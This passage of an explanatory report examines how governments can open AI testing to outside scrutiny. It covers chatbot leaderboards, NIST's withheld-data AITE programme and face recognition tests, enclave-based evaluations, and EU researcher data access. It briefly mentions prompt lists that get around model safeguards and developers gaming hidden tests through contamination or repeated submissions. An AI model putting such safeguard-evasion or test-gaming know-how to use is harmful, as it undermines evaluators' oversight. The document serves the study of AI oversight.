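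Critics raised the same point when the first ranking came out in late 2025 with Mistral Medium 3.1, a French model, in first place. The French AI school aivancity asked on its blog whether users' votes can measure a model's quality. Because the votes are public, researchers could test the suspicion that people reward replies for how they look.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did so with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. They reconstructed the text that each voter had seen at the moment of voting and counted its bold phrases, headings, lists, emoji and blocks of code. Then they added these counts to the Bradley-Terry model:

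log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + the sum of (weight of each feature × difference in that feature between the replies)

If formatting made no difference, the weights would be close to zero. For bold text, a difference of one standard deviation went with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into one of 54 to 46. Some of that was due to length, since long replies tend to contain more bold text. When the researchers also adjusted for length and vocabulary, the figure fell to 11%. This adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. One large Mistral model fell 33 places and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43.

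By then the official leaderboard had already begun to adjust for length and formatting. In late July 2026 it did so by default, though anyone could switch the adjustment off. With it on, GPT-5.3 ranked first instead of 47th, and the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium ranked 28th instead of second. Many readers would probably find the adjusted ranking more believable. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven benchmarks of ability, the unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better with all seven than the one adjusted for formatting, but the differences were too small to establish that either was better. Good models may lay out their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment penalises them for it. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side. Somebody would have to show people the same content with different formatting to settle the matter.

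The released data made this check on an official result possible. It was only partly an outside check, since Zilinskas works at compar:IA and the other two authors are at a Paris university. The site does not require accounts, so the release does not identify users, and nobody can tell from it whether a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes. The paper's analysis is also not fully repeatable, because the file that supplied the benchmark scores has since changed at its source, and the authors kept the matched scores but not the original file.

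### Dangerous test content

Some tests are dangerous to publish. To score a chatbot's answers about making a chemical weapon, an evaluator may need correct instructions to compare them with, and publishing the test would give those instructions to everyone. A list of prompts that reliably get around a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish for the same reason.

ISED Canada accepts this objection. It proposes that evaluators share such material only with vetted recipients who need it, and publish an account of how they built and validated the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. This is better than publishing nothing, but it loses most of the value of publication, because the public cannot find wrong answers in an answer key from a description of it.

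A better reply is that the software and the questions are separate. Inspect works with any dataset, so an institute could keep its weapons questions secret and still publish the procedure and the scorer. Outsiders could try both on harmless questions and find out, for instance, whether the scorer counts a polite refusal as a failure to answer. The objection also covers only a small part of what governments test. The example about Hannah's sweater, for instance, contains nothing hazardous. Partnership on AI similarly supports public datasets and tools, but thinks that attacks on a model that could expose national security risks belong in federal testbeds.

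Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is another reason besides danger to hold test items back. Even the Canadian institute would keep part of an ordinary benchmark private to limit it.

### Whose systems the tests cover

Governments also choose what to test. The releases in the table deal mostly with AI that companies build, and none records a government system's decisions about people. A government could publish hundreds of chatbot tests and look open about AI while nobody outside could examine the model that flags its benefit claimants. This need not be deliberate, since AI security institutes exist to study advanced models and publish tests of what they study.

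Supporters of publication can reply that open tools work on any system, including a government's. This is true of a public chatbot on a ministry's website, if the ministry allows automated testing, but much less true of a fraud model like the benefits agency's.

They can also point out that governments publish methods for testing their own AI. One UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells departments that build or buy AI systems to check for bias. It gives examples of the results they should record, such as a model missing 5% of the relevant cases in one group and 9% in another. For high-risk systems, it suggests that an external audit may be necessary before launch. But it describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments can adapt it.

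An outsider could use the framework to ask a department for a specific figure, such as its error rate for each group. The department would still have to calculate the figure and agree to release it.

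## The case for withholding test data and publishing scores

When a government publishes a test, developers can read it too. A test score is useful because it predicts how a system will handle similar new tasks. The prediction fails if someone has prepared the system for the exact items on the test.

Suppose a chatbot can answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, and a public test contains 100 of them. If it memorised the answers to 30 during training, it will score about 72, which is those 30 plus 60% of the other 70. A rival that can answer 65% of such questions and has memorised none will score about 65. The weaker chatbot scores higher, and nobody can tell from the scores alone that it is weaker. This can happen without any cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people copy and discuss popular tests. Researchers disagree about how far such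 contamination distorts real scores, but it cannot affect a test whose items the tester has never shared.

Governments hold visa photographs, police videos and medical records that would make realistic tests, but they can't publish them without exposing the people in them. Without withheld tests, the public would usually not hear about any test on such data. A neutral tester also runs every system on the same items with the same scoring rule, whereas developers who test their own models can choose the benchmarks and settings that suit them.

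### How NIST's new programme works

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests AI models on withheld data. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. In return, they learn how leading models do on their problem without running the tests themselves. Model providers submit models and learn how these compare with others on the same data.

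Anyone who accepts the rules can apply for either role, so a university or a charity could in principle supply a test. In the early phases, though, NIST will choose data providers by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects the tests to have. It will test models in the order they arrive.

According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for information that is not secret but that agencies must still safeguard. The road map lists adequate security for this kind of operational data as a feature of the finished programme, so an agency with sensitive case files may have to wait until then.

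NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will add very few tests and models while it practises working with outside collaborators. In the second, it will widen the range of tasks and ways of measuring performance. The third phase is for rapid growth, and the fourth is for continued growth as needs change. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation. It has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

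A public leaderboard will show the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. NIST will also name the organisation that submitted the model and update its summary reports at least once a year, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. NIST says the public will benefit because AITE will help to speed up AI innovation and improve everyday life; scrutiny is not the main aim.

### The first three tests

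Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful for building quantum computers. Experts need a lot of trial and error to tune them. In the test, a model receives an image of a device's electrical response and gives the probabilities that the image shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST (2026) used custom software to work out the correct answers from the physics, and four experts independently inspected every labelled diagram.

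In the genomics test, the model receives an image of sequencing data with a list of variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. It decides whether the whole list is correct. Because most of the genome contains no variants, NIST (2026) selected difficult regions. The answers come from a highly accurate reconstruction of the genome that experts confirmed, but an expert only spot-checked the test data.

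In the public safety test, a model receives three frames from a video and classifies whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The videos follow scripts, and most show the scene from a distance. NIST (2026) had people watch them and record the correct answers.

NIST launched AITE with results from a single open-source model, which it calls Example Model 1. The model came out in autumn 2025, and NIST dates the test data to April 2026, so the model cannot have trained on these test sets. NIST planned to begin testing other models in August, and as of mid-August its *AITE Test Results* still listed only the example. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

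| Test | Items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genomics | 10,000 images | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1 or 0.01, depending on the formula |

The last column is not on the leaderboard, but anyone can work it out from the formulas that NIST publishes. For quantum dots, the formula is

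score = average over all images of [(p₀ − t₀)² + (p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)²] ÷ 3

where the p's are the model's probabilities for no dot, one dot and two dots, and the t's are the correct ones. A model that always answers one third for each will score at most (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or 0.22. The example model did worse than that. It may still have had some skill, because confident mistakes are costly under this formula. A model that was completely sure of every answer would score 0.27 if it was wrong about 40% of the time.

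The genomics score is the average of two error rates: the share of incorrect lists that the model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer would score 0.50. The example model scored 0.56, and the interval is narrow enough that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Reversing all its answers would have given 0.44. The difficult regions may cause the model to make consistent errors, the question may be worded confusingly, or the answer key may contain errors. If the test were public, a sceptic could probably find out by reading a few dozen items.

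The public safety score is harder to interpret. The final formula in NIST's specification is

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The weight of 1,980 assumes that a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss and that an event is taking place in 1% of cases, which puts the odds against an event at 99 to 1 (20 × 99 = 1,980). A model that always answers "no" would score 1, and a single false alarm in the 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to a model's score. A score of 0.07 would therefore mean that the example model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, which would be excellent.

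However, the specification also gives the cost before a final adjustment. In that version, a model that always answers "no" scores 0.01, so a score of 0.07 would be about seven times worse. The results page describes the metric only as a weighted combination of the two error rates, which fits both versions. NIST could settle which one it used by publishing the two rates separately.

Outsiders can also dispute the weights. It is odd to treat a false alarm as 20 times worse than a missed emergency, since a dispatcher who checks some images unnecessarily loses only a little time, while a missed emergency could lead to deaths. Treating the miss as 20 times worse instead would reduce the weight on false alarms from 1,980 to about 5, and could change which model ranks first.

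Because AITE has so few datasets and tasks, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new ones. It thinks some generalisation might be possible once AITE has many.

### The precedent of face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software on withheld photographs for much longer. It ran these tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 until July 2023, when it split them into one programme for recognising people and another for analysing images, for example to estimate someone's age.

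To enter NIST's 2024 test of face recognition in video, developers had to sign an agreement, adapt their software to NIST's published interface, run a validation package and send NIST the encrypted software, according to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*. Participation was free and open to developers worldwide. In the main tests, NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its own machines as on the developer's. It then runs the software on government photographs that the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates.

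*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST keeps the photographs from leaking by forbidding the software to contact any server. If the software tries, NIST stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports. This rule would be hard to apply to most commercial chatbots, because they run on their developers' servers and a tester has to send every question there. AITE's example model avoids this problem because it is open source, and testers can run such models on their own machines.

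A developer can learn something about hidden data from scores alone, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. NIST therefore accepts only one submission from each developer every four months in its main face recognition tests. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and NIST scores them all on the same 1,000 questions. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 82.4% through luck. With three versions, a year's worth under NIST's rule, the best will score about 81.1%.

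### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka measured how these errors vary with sex, age and race or country of birth in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration benefit applications, and pictures of travellers crossing the border.

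False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. At a factor of 100, an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of people in 100,000 in one group wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 in another. On the immigration application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, but a number of algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. On the mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

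False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on photo quality. A false negative often means only that a person has to try a passport gate a second time, but a false positive in a search for visa fraud could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

The study also corrected two common errors. Commentators had often cited Gender Shades and similar work as evidence against face recognition, although that research tested software that guesses a person's sex. Many academic studies of face recognition had compared groups after setting the same false positive rate for each, which hides differences in that rate. Most real systems use one threshold for everybody, so the researchers did too.

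An outsider would have struggled to get photographs like these, labeled with each person's age and sex, from working police and immigration systems. But only the mugshots were also labeled by race, so the researchers used country of birth for the other photographs and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

These figures are out of date because they describe software from 2019 or earlier. Even then, the algorithms differed a lot, and the researchers detected no difference in false positives for some of the most accurate database-search algorithms.

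### What the current face tests show

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now includes a table, last updated in March 2025, with separate figures for each algorithm that compares two photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. It then reports the highest and lowest false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes, and the ratio between them. Each pair shows two people of the same sex, age group and region, who tend to be harder to tell apart than random strangers.

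NIST finds that false positive rates can vary between groups even when the photographs are good, and one possible cause is that developers trained an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Someone who knows which algorithm a police force uses can look up its figures if its maker submitted it to NIST.

The ratio alone does not show how many people an algorithm will wrongly match. Some systems compare one photograph with every photograph in a database. Searching a million photographs this way produces an average of 0.1 false matches if the rate is one per 10 million comparisons, and 10 if it is one per 100,000. Both the ratio and the underlying rates matter, and NIST publishes them side by side.

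The tests continue, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported a March 2026 update that included two companies' first submissions. In May, the same trade publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms. Age estimation is a separate task from face recognition, so this is not evidence that the differences in face recognition are shrinking too.

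### Developers who stay away

Participation in AITE and the face tests is voluntary. A developer that expects a poor score can stay away, so the average system on a leaderboard may be better than the average system on the market. In 2020 Rank One, a face recognition company, said that several prominent competitors had not submitted software for one of NIST's tests in three years or more, and told buyers to avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Rank One had done well in the tests and stood to gain from the claim, but anyone could check it against NIST's published list of submissions.

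Developers may also submit software that differs from what they sell. The algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes, and some were not available as finished products. Grother and colleagues therefore advised system operators to measure the accuracy of their own algorithms on their own images.

AITE continues this voluntary approach. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described it as part of a wider Trump administration strategy of asking developers to submit models without compelling them. Governments could more easily require testing of the systems they use themselves. They could refuse to buy face recognition software that its maker has not submitted to NIST, and require that the version they buy is the one NIST tested. A police force or benefits agency that builds its own model would still need a separate rule.

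### The people in the photographs

Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont objected in 2019 that the people in NIST's test photographs had not consented to being used in tests. Grother and colleagues noted that an agency had collected each set of photographs for an authorised purpose. But a visa applicant has agreed at most to an identity check, and someone under arrest has little choice about being photographed at all. NIST's 2019 guidance to developers also covered images of child sexual exploitation, in which the faces belong to victims.

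Withholding the photographs answers only part of this objection. It keeps strangers from seeing them, which matters a great deal for victims and for people who were arrested but never convicted. But the tests still use the photographs. Companies learn from the tests how to improve their products, and governments may then use those products on the same groups of people.

NIST's defenders can point out that its tests found many of the errors fall on Black, Asian and American Indian people, which a test without their faces could not have shown. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it does not justify using people's photographs without asking them. NIST could, for example, ask visa applicants for permission to use their photographs in tests and make clear that refusing would not affect their applications. Some groups might refuse more often than others, which would make the sample less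 representative, but NIST could measure and report that.

Another option is to stage the data. For an earlier NIST dataset on emergencies, 19 stunt actors and 14 public safety officials acted out incidents at a military training site in Indiana in front of about 30 cameras. VentureBeat's *The utopian promise and dystopian potential of real-time detection* reported that everything in the dataset was staged or invented, including more than 50 hours of radio traffic and emergency calls. AITE's scripted videos are also staged. Actors can agree to take part, and even to let NIST publish the footage later. Staging suits events better than faces, since no cast of actors could replace 8.49 million people. Acted emergencies may also be easier or harder for a model than real ones.

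### How outsiders could check a withheld test

Publishing the methods is the easiest remedy, and NIST already does much of it. Outsiders can tell from the published formulas that the example model did worse than uninformed guessing on two of the three tests. They can also use the specifications to compare how carefully NIST checked the answers. For example, four experts inspected all the quantum dot labels, while the public safety specification gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

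AITE would be easier to check if NIST followed a principle from its own face recognition work. Grother and colleagues insisted on reporting false positives and false negatives separately, because they harm different people. The genomics and public safety leaderboards combine both kinds of error into one number.

Sample items show outsiders what kind of questions a test contains. NIST has published samples for ActEV, its tests of software that spots activities in video. Its *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) defined each activity precisely. "Opening a trunk", for instance, starts when the lid begins to move and ends when it stops. NIST ran some submissions on withheld video, but its *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) also pointed participants to a public test set and to labels for 160 hours of related footage. Outsiders can find unclear definitions and careless labelling in such a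 sample, but they still have to trust that the hidden items resemble it. Publishing samples of photographs of real people would also make the consent problem worse.

NIST also states how uncertain each AITE score is, using a method called the bootstrap. For quantum dots, it draws 641 images at random from the 641 in the test, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. The resulting interval shows how much the score depends on which images happened to be in the test. It does not account for mistakes in the answer key, because every redrawn set uses the same answer key.

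*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a NIST method that also estimates how difficult each item is. NIST could publish those estimates without the items. Outsiders would then at least know how many items looked suspicious, since an item that strong models fail and weak ones pass may well have a wrong answer in the key.

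Outsiders can read the questions and correct the answers only if the tester releases the test items. A tester can do so without spoiling a current test by waiting until it has replaced the old items. The AITE road map does not provide for such releases, but they would suit the quantum dot images, which show no people, and probably the scripted videos if the actors agreed. If outsiders found many errors in the old answers, they would have good reason to doubt the new ones, provided that NIST had prepared both in the same way.

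If NIST retired a test set, it would have to pay experts to prepare new items, and it could no longer use the old set to compare future models fairly with past ones. Outsiders would also learn of a mistake only after people had relied on the scores, perhaps for years. ActEV, for example, used one test set in several competitions from 2022 to 2024.

NIST can never release its visa photographs and mugshots in this way either. An outside check of those images would require NIST to let independent examiners inspect them and their labels under conditions that protect the people pictured.

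## The case for controlled access

The data that would reveal most about how an AI system treats people usually describe real people, so a government can't publish them as they are. Altering them to hide people's identities can make an audit's results wrong. Companies also have secrets, such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that companies guard the weights because training is expensive and a thief could misuse the model.

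Supporters of controlled access want approved examiners to work on the real material under safeguards and publish what they find. Their best argument is that the public would otherwise have to rely on whatever the agency or company chooses to report. For instance, an approved examiner could check the benefits agency's four totals against the files and ask questions the agency had never considered or preferred to avoid.

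### Secure research facilities

Statistical agencies have let outside researchers work on confidential personal records for decades. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks five questions, which it calls the Five Safes. Is the project a proper use of the data? Is the researcher trustworthy? Does the setting prevent copying? Do the files contain only the detail the project needs? Could the results reveal anything about an individual? In the United States, researchers who use the Census Bureau's confidential data swear a lifelong oath of secrecy and can go to prison for up to five years if they break it.

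In a typical facility, the researcher uses a computer with no internet connection and works on files without names or addresses. The researcher can read individual rows and run almost any analysis, but can't take anything away until staff have checked it. Suppose a researcher at the benefits agency wants to take out a table of flagged claimants by town and nationality. If a town has only one Peruvian claimant, the neighbours could learn from the table that the agency suspected that person of fraud. The staff would merge the small groups or refuse the table. They also have to compare each table with earlier ones. If one table shows 150 flagged people in a region, and another shows 149 for the same region without one village, anyone can work out that the model flagged one person in that village.

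The four totals for the false positive rates would pass this check easily. The researcher could also find mistakes that don't show in the totals, such as claims marked "no fraud" that nobody investigated.

According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, researchers who use facilities may have to travel to them and take on legal liability, and other people can't easily repeat the studies. These drawbacks are real, but OpenMined is a non-profit that develops an alternative, so it has a reason to stress them.

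### Sending questions to the data

The alternative lets researchers analyse data they never see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe two trials of OpenMined's software, PySyft, and are enthusiastic about both. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined has thanked for early funding and support.

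The first trial took place in 2023 under the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed to tackle extremist content online after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the French video platform Dailymotion recommended sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion put details of each video, including a measure of how strongly its algorithm recommended it, on a secure server. The company gave the researchers made-up data to use while writing their code. They then sent the code to Dailymotion with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, and the researchers received only the answer.

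The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. The top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn, which took part in a similar audit, spread its recommendations more evenly. Beers and Toner report that the audit arrangement avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

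An answer can still give away something about a person, as the example of the village shows. The researchers therefore also used differential privacy, a method that adds a small random error to each answer. Its guarantee takes the form of a limit:

probability of an answer with a person's record included ≤ e^ε × probability of the same answer without it

The data owner chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value protects people better but requires larger errors. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any given answer at most about 11% more likely. A standard method for counts adds an average error of about 10 in either direction. If the benefits agency's 150 wrongly flagged claimants became 140 or 160, the false positive rate for group A would be 14% or 16%, still clearly above group B's 10%. For a group of only 20 claimants, an error of that size would make the answer useless. Each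 extra answer also reveals a little more, so the owner has to limit how many questions researchers ask.

The researchers had to trust Dailymotion to load complete and genuine records, because the set-up had no way to detect missing ones. Beers and Toner hope that future versions will include checks to stop owners from deleting records or substituting a different model. Ordinary mistakes are also harder to catch when researchers see only mock data. They can't notice, for example, that the real file has "no fraud" in the wrong rows.

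Amsterdam did something similar by hand when it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its welfare records and handed over the totals. PySyft makes this quicker, and the data owner approves the exact code before it runs.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Remote queries work when the owner holds all the data. It is harder for a government to test a company's model using its own secret questions, because the company could train on the questions if it received them, and the model could leak if the company handed it over. NIST's AITE programme solves this by having both sides trust NIST. A secure enclave reduces how much both sides have to trust anyone.

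An enclave is a computer chip, or part of one, that encrypts everything in its working memory so even the computer's operator can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software the chip is running. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software it has approved, and sends its secrets to the enclave only if they match.

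In 2024 OpenMined tried this out with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and the institute put a set of biology questions on another. Each also supplied a mock version for the other side to see.
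2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions.
3. Both organisations read the code and approved it. Neither needed to see the other's real model or questions to do so.
4. After the checks on the enclave's software, the model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave ran the test and sent the results only to the researcher. It then deleted what was left and shut down.

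The trial took 28 minutes, with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The model treated as secret was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the researcher could see its full architecture, which a company would normally hide. The test consisted of five questions from a public dataset. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on a computation and run it together, but not that either would risk its real secrets this way.

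Google went further in 2026, with tests that involved real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The evaluators didn't see the model's weights, and Google didn't see the prompts or the replies. The model was one of Google's smaller ones and ran on a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues have yet to try the method on the largest models, which need many chips working together.

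| | Dailymotion, 2023 | Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Google and AVERI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider brought | A question and code | Test questions | Test prompts |
| What the outsider saw | Mock data and the answer | The model's architecture and the results | The model's replies |
| What the owner saw | The question and the code | The test code | Neither the prompts nor the replies |
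| Real secrets? | Yes, the company's | No, both sides used public material | Yes, on both sides |
| Whom the outsider had to trust | Dailymotion, to load honest data | The chip makers and the services that checked the enclave | The chip makers and, for several steps, Google |

Encryption keeps the operator out of the enclave, but the software inside could still copy the prompts and send them elsewhere. An evaluator would normally guard against this by reading the code, which the company may want to keep secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, none of which can send data out. Gemini relied on some of Google's own operations, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody outside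 Google could inspect.

Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Outsiders couldn't check the fingerprint for themselves because they couldn't fully rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave. Google may therefore have been able to get at the data without colluding with the chip maker, although the usual assurance is that an operator would have to. Nothing suggests that Google looked at AVERI's prompts, and they were much better protected than if AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary interface, where the company receives prompts as plain text. But the arrangement depended too much on Google to justify the paper's term "cryptographic guarantees".

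Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their paper is evidence about the method and not about how safe Gemini is.

### A legal right to data

All three trials depended on the owner's consent. Beers and Toner note that owners could refuse any question in the trials they describe, and they suggest legislation for cases in which an owner turns down important research. Owners can also withdraw access after granting it. X, then called Twitter, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular research tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

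The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the leading example of a legal right to such data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask these companies directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the conditions for approval in Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their EU base. Applicants must

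- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- ask only for data that the project needs;
- study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content, or what companies do about them; and
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. Companies can suggest how researchers should access it, but the regulator decides, according to the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The regulator's authority is the main difference from the Dailymotion trial, in which the company under examination approved the questions.

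The right was due to start in February 2024, but the detailed rules came into force only on 29 October 2025. In the first week, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read Google's AI-written summary (AlgorithmWatch, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

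That may since have changed. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for its Google investigation, though the group's own announcement, from October 2025, mentions only the request. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, with duties beginning in January 2027. Researchers will then be able to request internal data about its search function. It is less clear whether they can also get data about conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

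### Extending access to the government's own AI

The DSA doesn't cover a benefits agency's fraud model, but the case for access to one is at least as strong. Public bodies can use AI to help decide who receives a pension, housing assistance or unemployment benefit, and the people affected often can't tell whether the system discriminated against them, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explained in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe.

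Proposals for controlled access to public-sector AI are less developed, and the section on sharing in the current US memo on federal AI no longer mentions controlled access. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, to use enclaves when a public funder has AI help assess grant applications. A signed fingerprint could later help establish which model and instructions the funder had used, which would be useful to an applicant who suspected the funder had switched models halfway through. The fingerprint alone wouldn't show whether the model treated some groups worse than others.

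A law modelled on the DSA could fill more of the gap. It would let approved examiners request an agency's case files, the model's outputs and investigation results, and require the agency to provide them in a secure facility. The agency already holds these records, and governments already know how to run such facilities. Deciding who should approve the examiners is harder, since the government would be choosing who may investigate it. A body that the agency's minister can't overrule, such as an independent data protection authority, would be a better choice than the agency.

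### Approval can exclude critics

A company or agency that controls access has an incentive to turn away people who are likely to find fault. It can do this without openly refusing anyone, by asking for more paperwork, approving only harmless questions, or declining to work again with a researcher who embarrassed it. Researchers who need continued access may soften their criticism even if nobody asks them to.

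Rules can also exclude people. The DSA requires applicants for internal data to belong to a research organisation, such as a university. That probably rules out freelance journalists and small tenants' groups, and even an investigative newsroom like Lighthouse Reports might struggle to qualify. Journalists and campaigners have done much of the outside scrutiny of government algorithms, so excluding them is a serious loss.

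Supporters can reply that the law should set the criteria for access and that the owner should not decide who gets it. The DSA does this, and none of its seven conditions concerns an applicant's opinions. AlgorithmWatch, a persistent critic of Google and of the Commission's enforcement, could apply. Rejected applicants can learn why and challenge the decision in court. Regulators could also publish every refusal with its reasons, so outsiders could see whether critics are rejected more often than others. A law on public-sector AI could admit journalists who agree to the same security rules as academics.

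These measures would work better against deliberate exclusion than against self-censorship, because researchers who censor themselves have no refusal to appeal. Both problems are also a reason to keep publishing whatever is safe to publish, so that people who are refused access or never apply for it still have something to work with.

### The cost of applying

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer sought TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the DSA's data access portal opened, and two of its three members had taken part in a pilot on how the process would work. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

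One reason was that the applicants had failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also prepared the application to the standard of a research grant, when the regulator needed something that would stand up in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers, security staff and data managers from the start. A large university employs such people, though few researchers know them, while a small charity may have none.

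Some of this burden is temporary. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before the regulators had published much guidance, and later applicants can learn from their mistakes. Goanta and Iamnitchi also accept that access to such sensitive data should come with strict safeguards. Technology can reduce other burdens. A researcher who sends code to the data doesn't have to travel, or prove that a university's computers are safe enough to store the records. But software doesn't remove the need for agreement. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck, even for organisations as well staffed as Google.

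Governments could cover more of the cost of controlled access by running the secure facility, providing standard contracts and employing staff to help small groups apply. This would cost far less than having every applicant build its own system. Without such help, controlled access will mostly serve large universities and well-funded institutes, which may not ask the questions that people claiming benefits would ask.

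### Findings that the public cannot repeat

Anyone can recalculate compar:IA's chatbot ranking from the published votes, but readers can't check the false positive rates that an approved researcher reports for a fraud model. Even the study's peer reviewers may have no right to see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect this to be a problem for DSA research, because contracts will prevent researchers from sharing data outside their team.

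Supporters can answer that a finding can be trusted if someone independent of both the owner and the first team can repeat it, even if not everyone can. A regulator could approve a second team, perhaps one that expects a different result, to rerun the analysis on the same records. The first team could publish its code and the mock data so that anyone could look for errors in the method. Where the analysis runs in an enclave, the signed fingerprint can help show that the published code produced the result.

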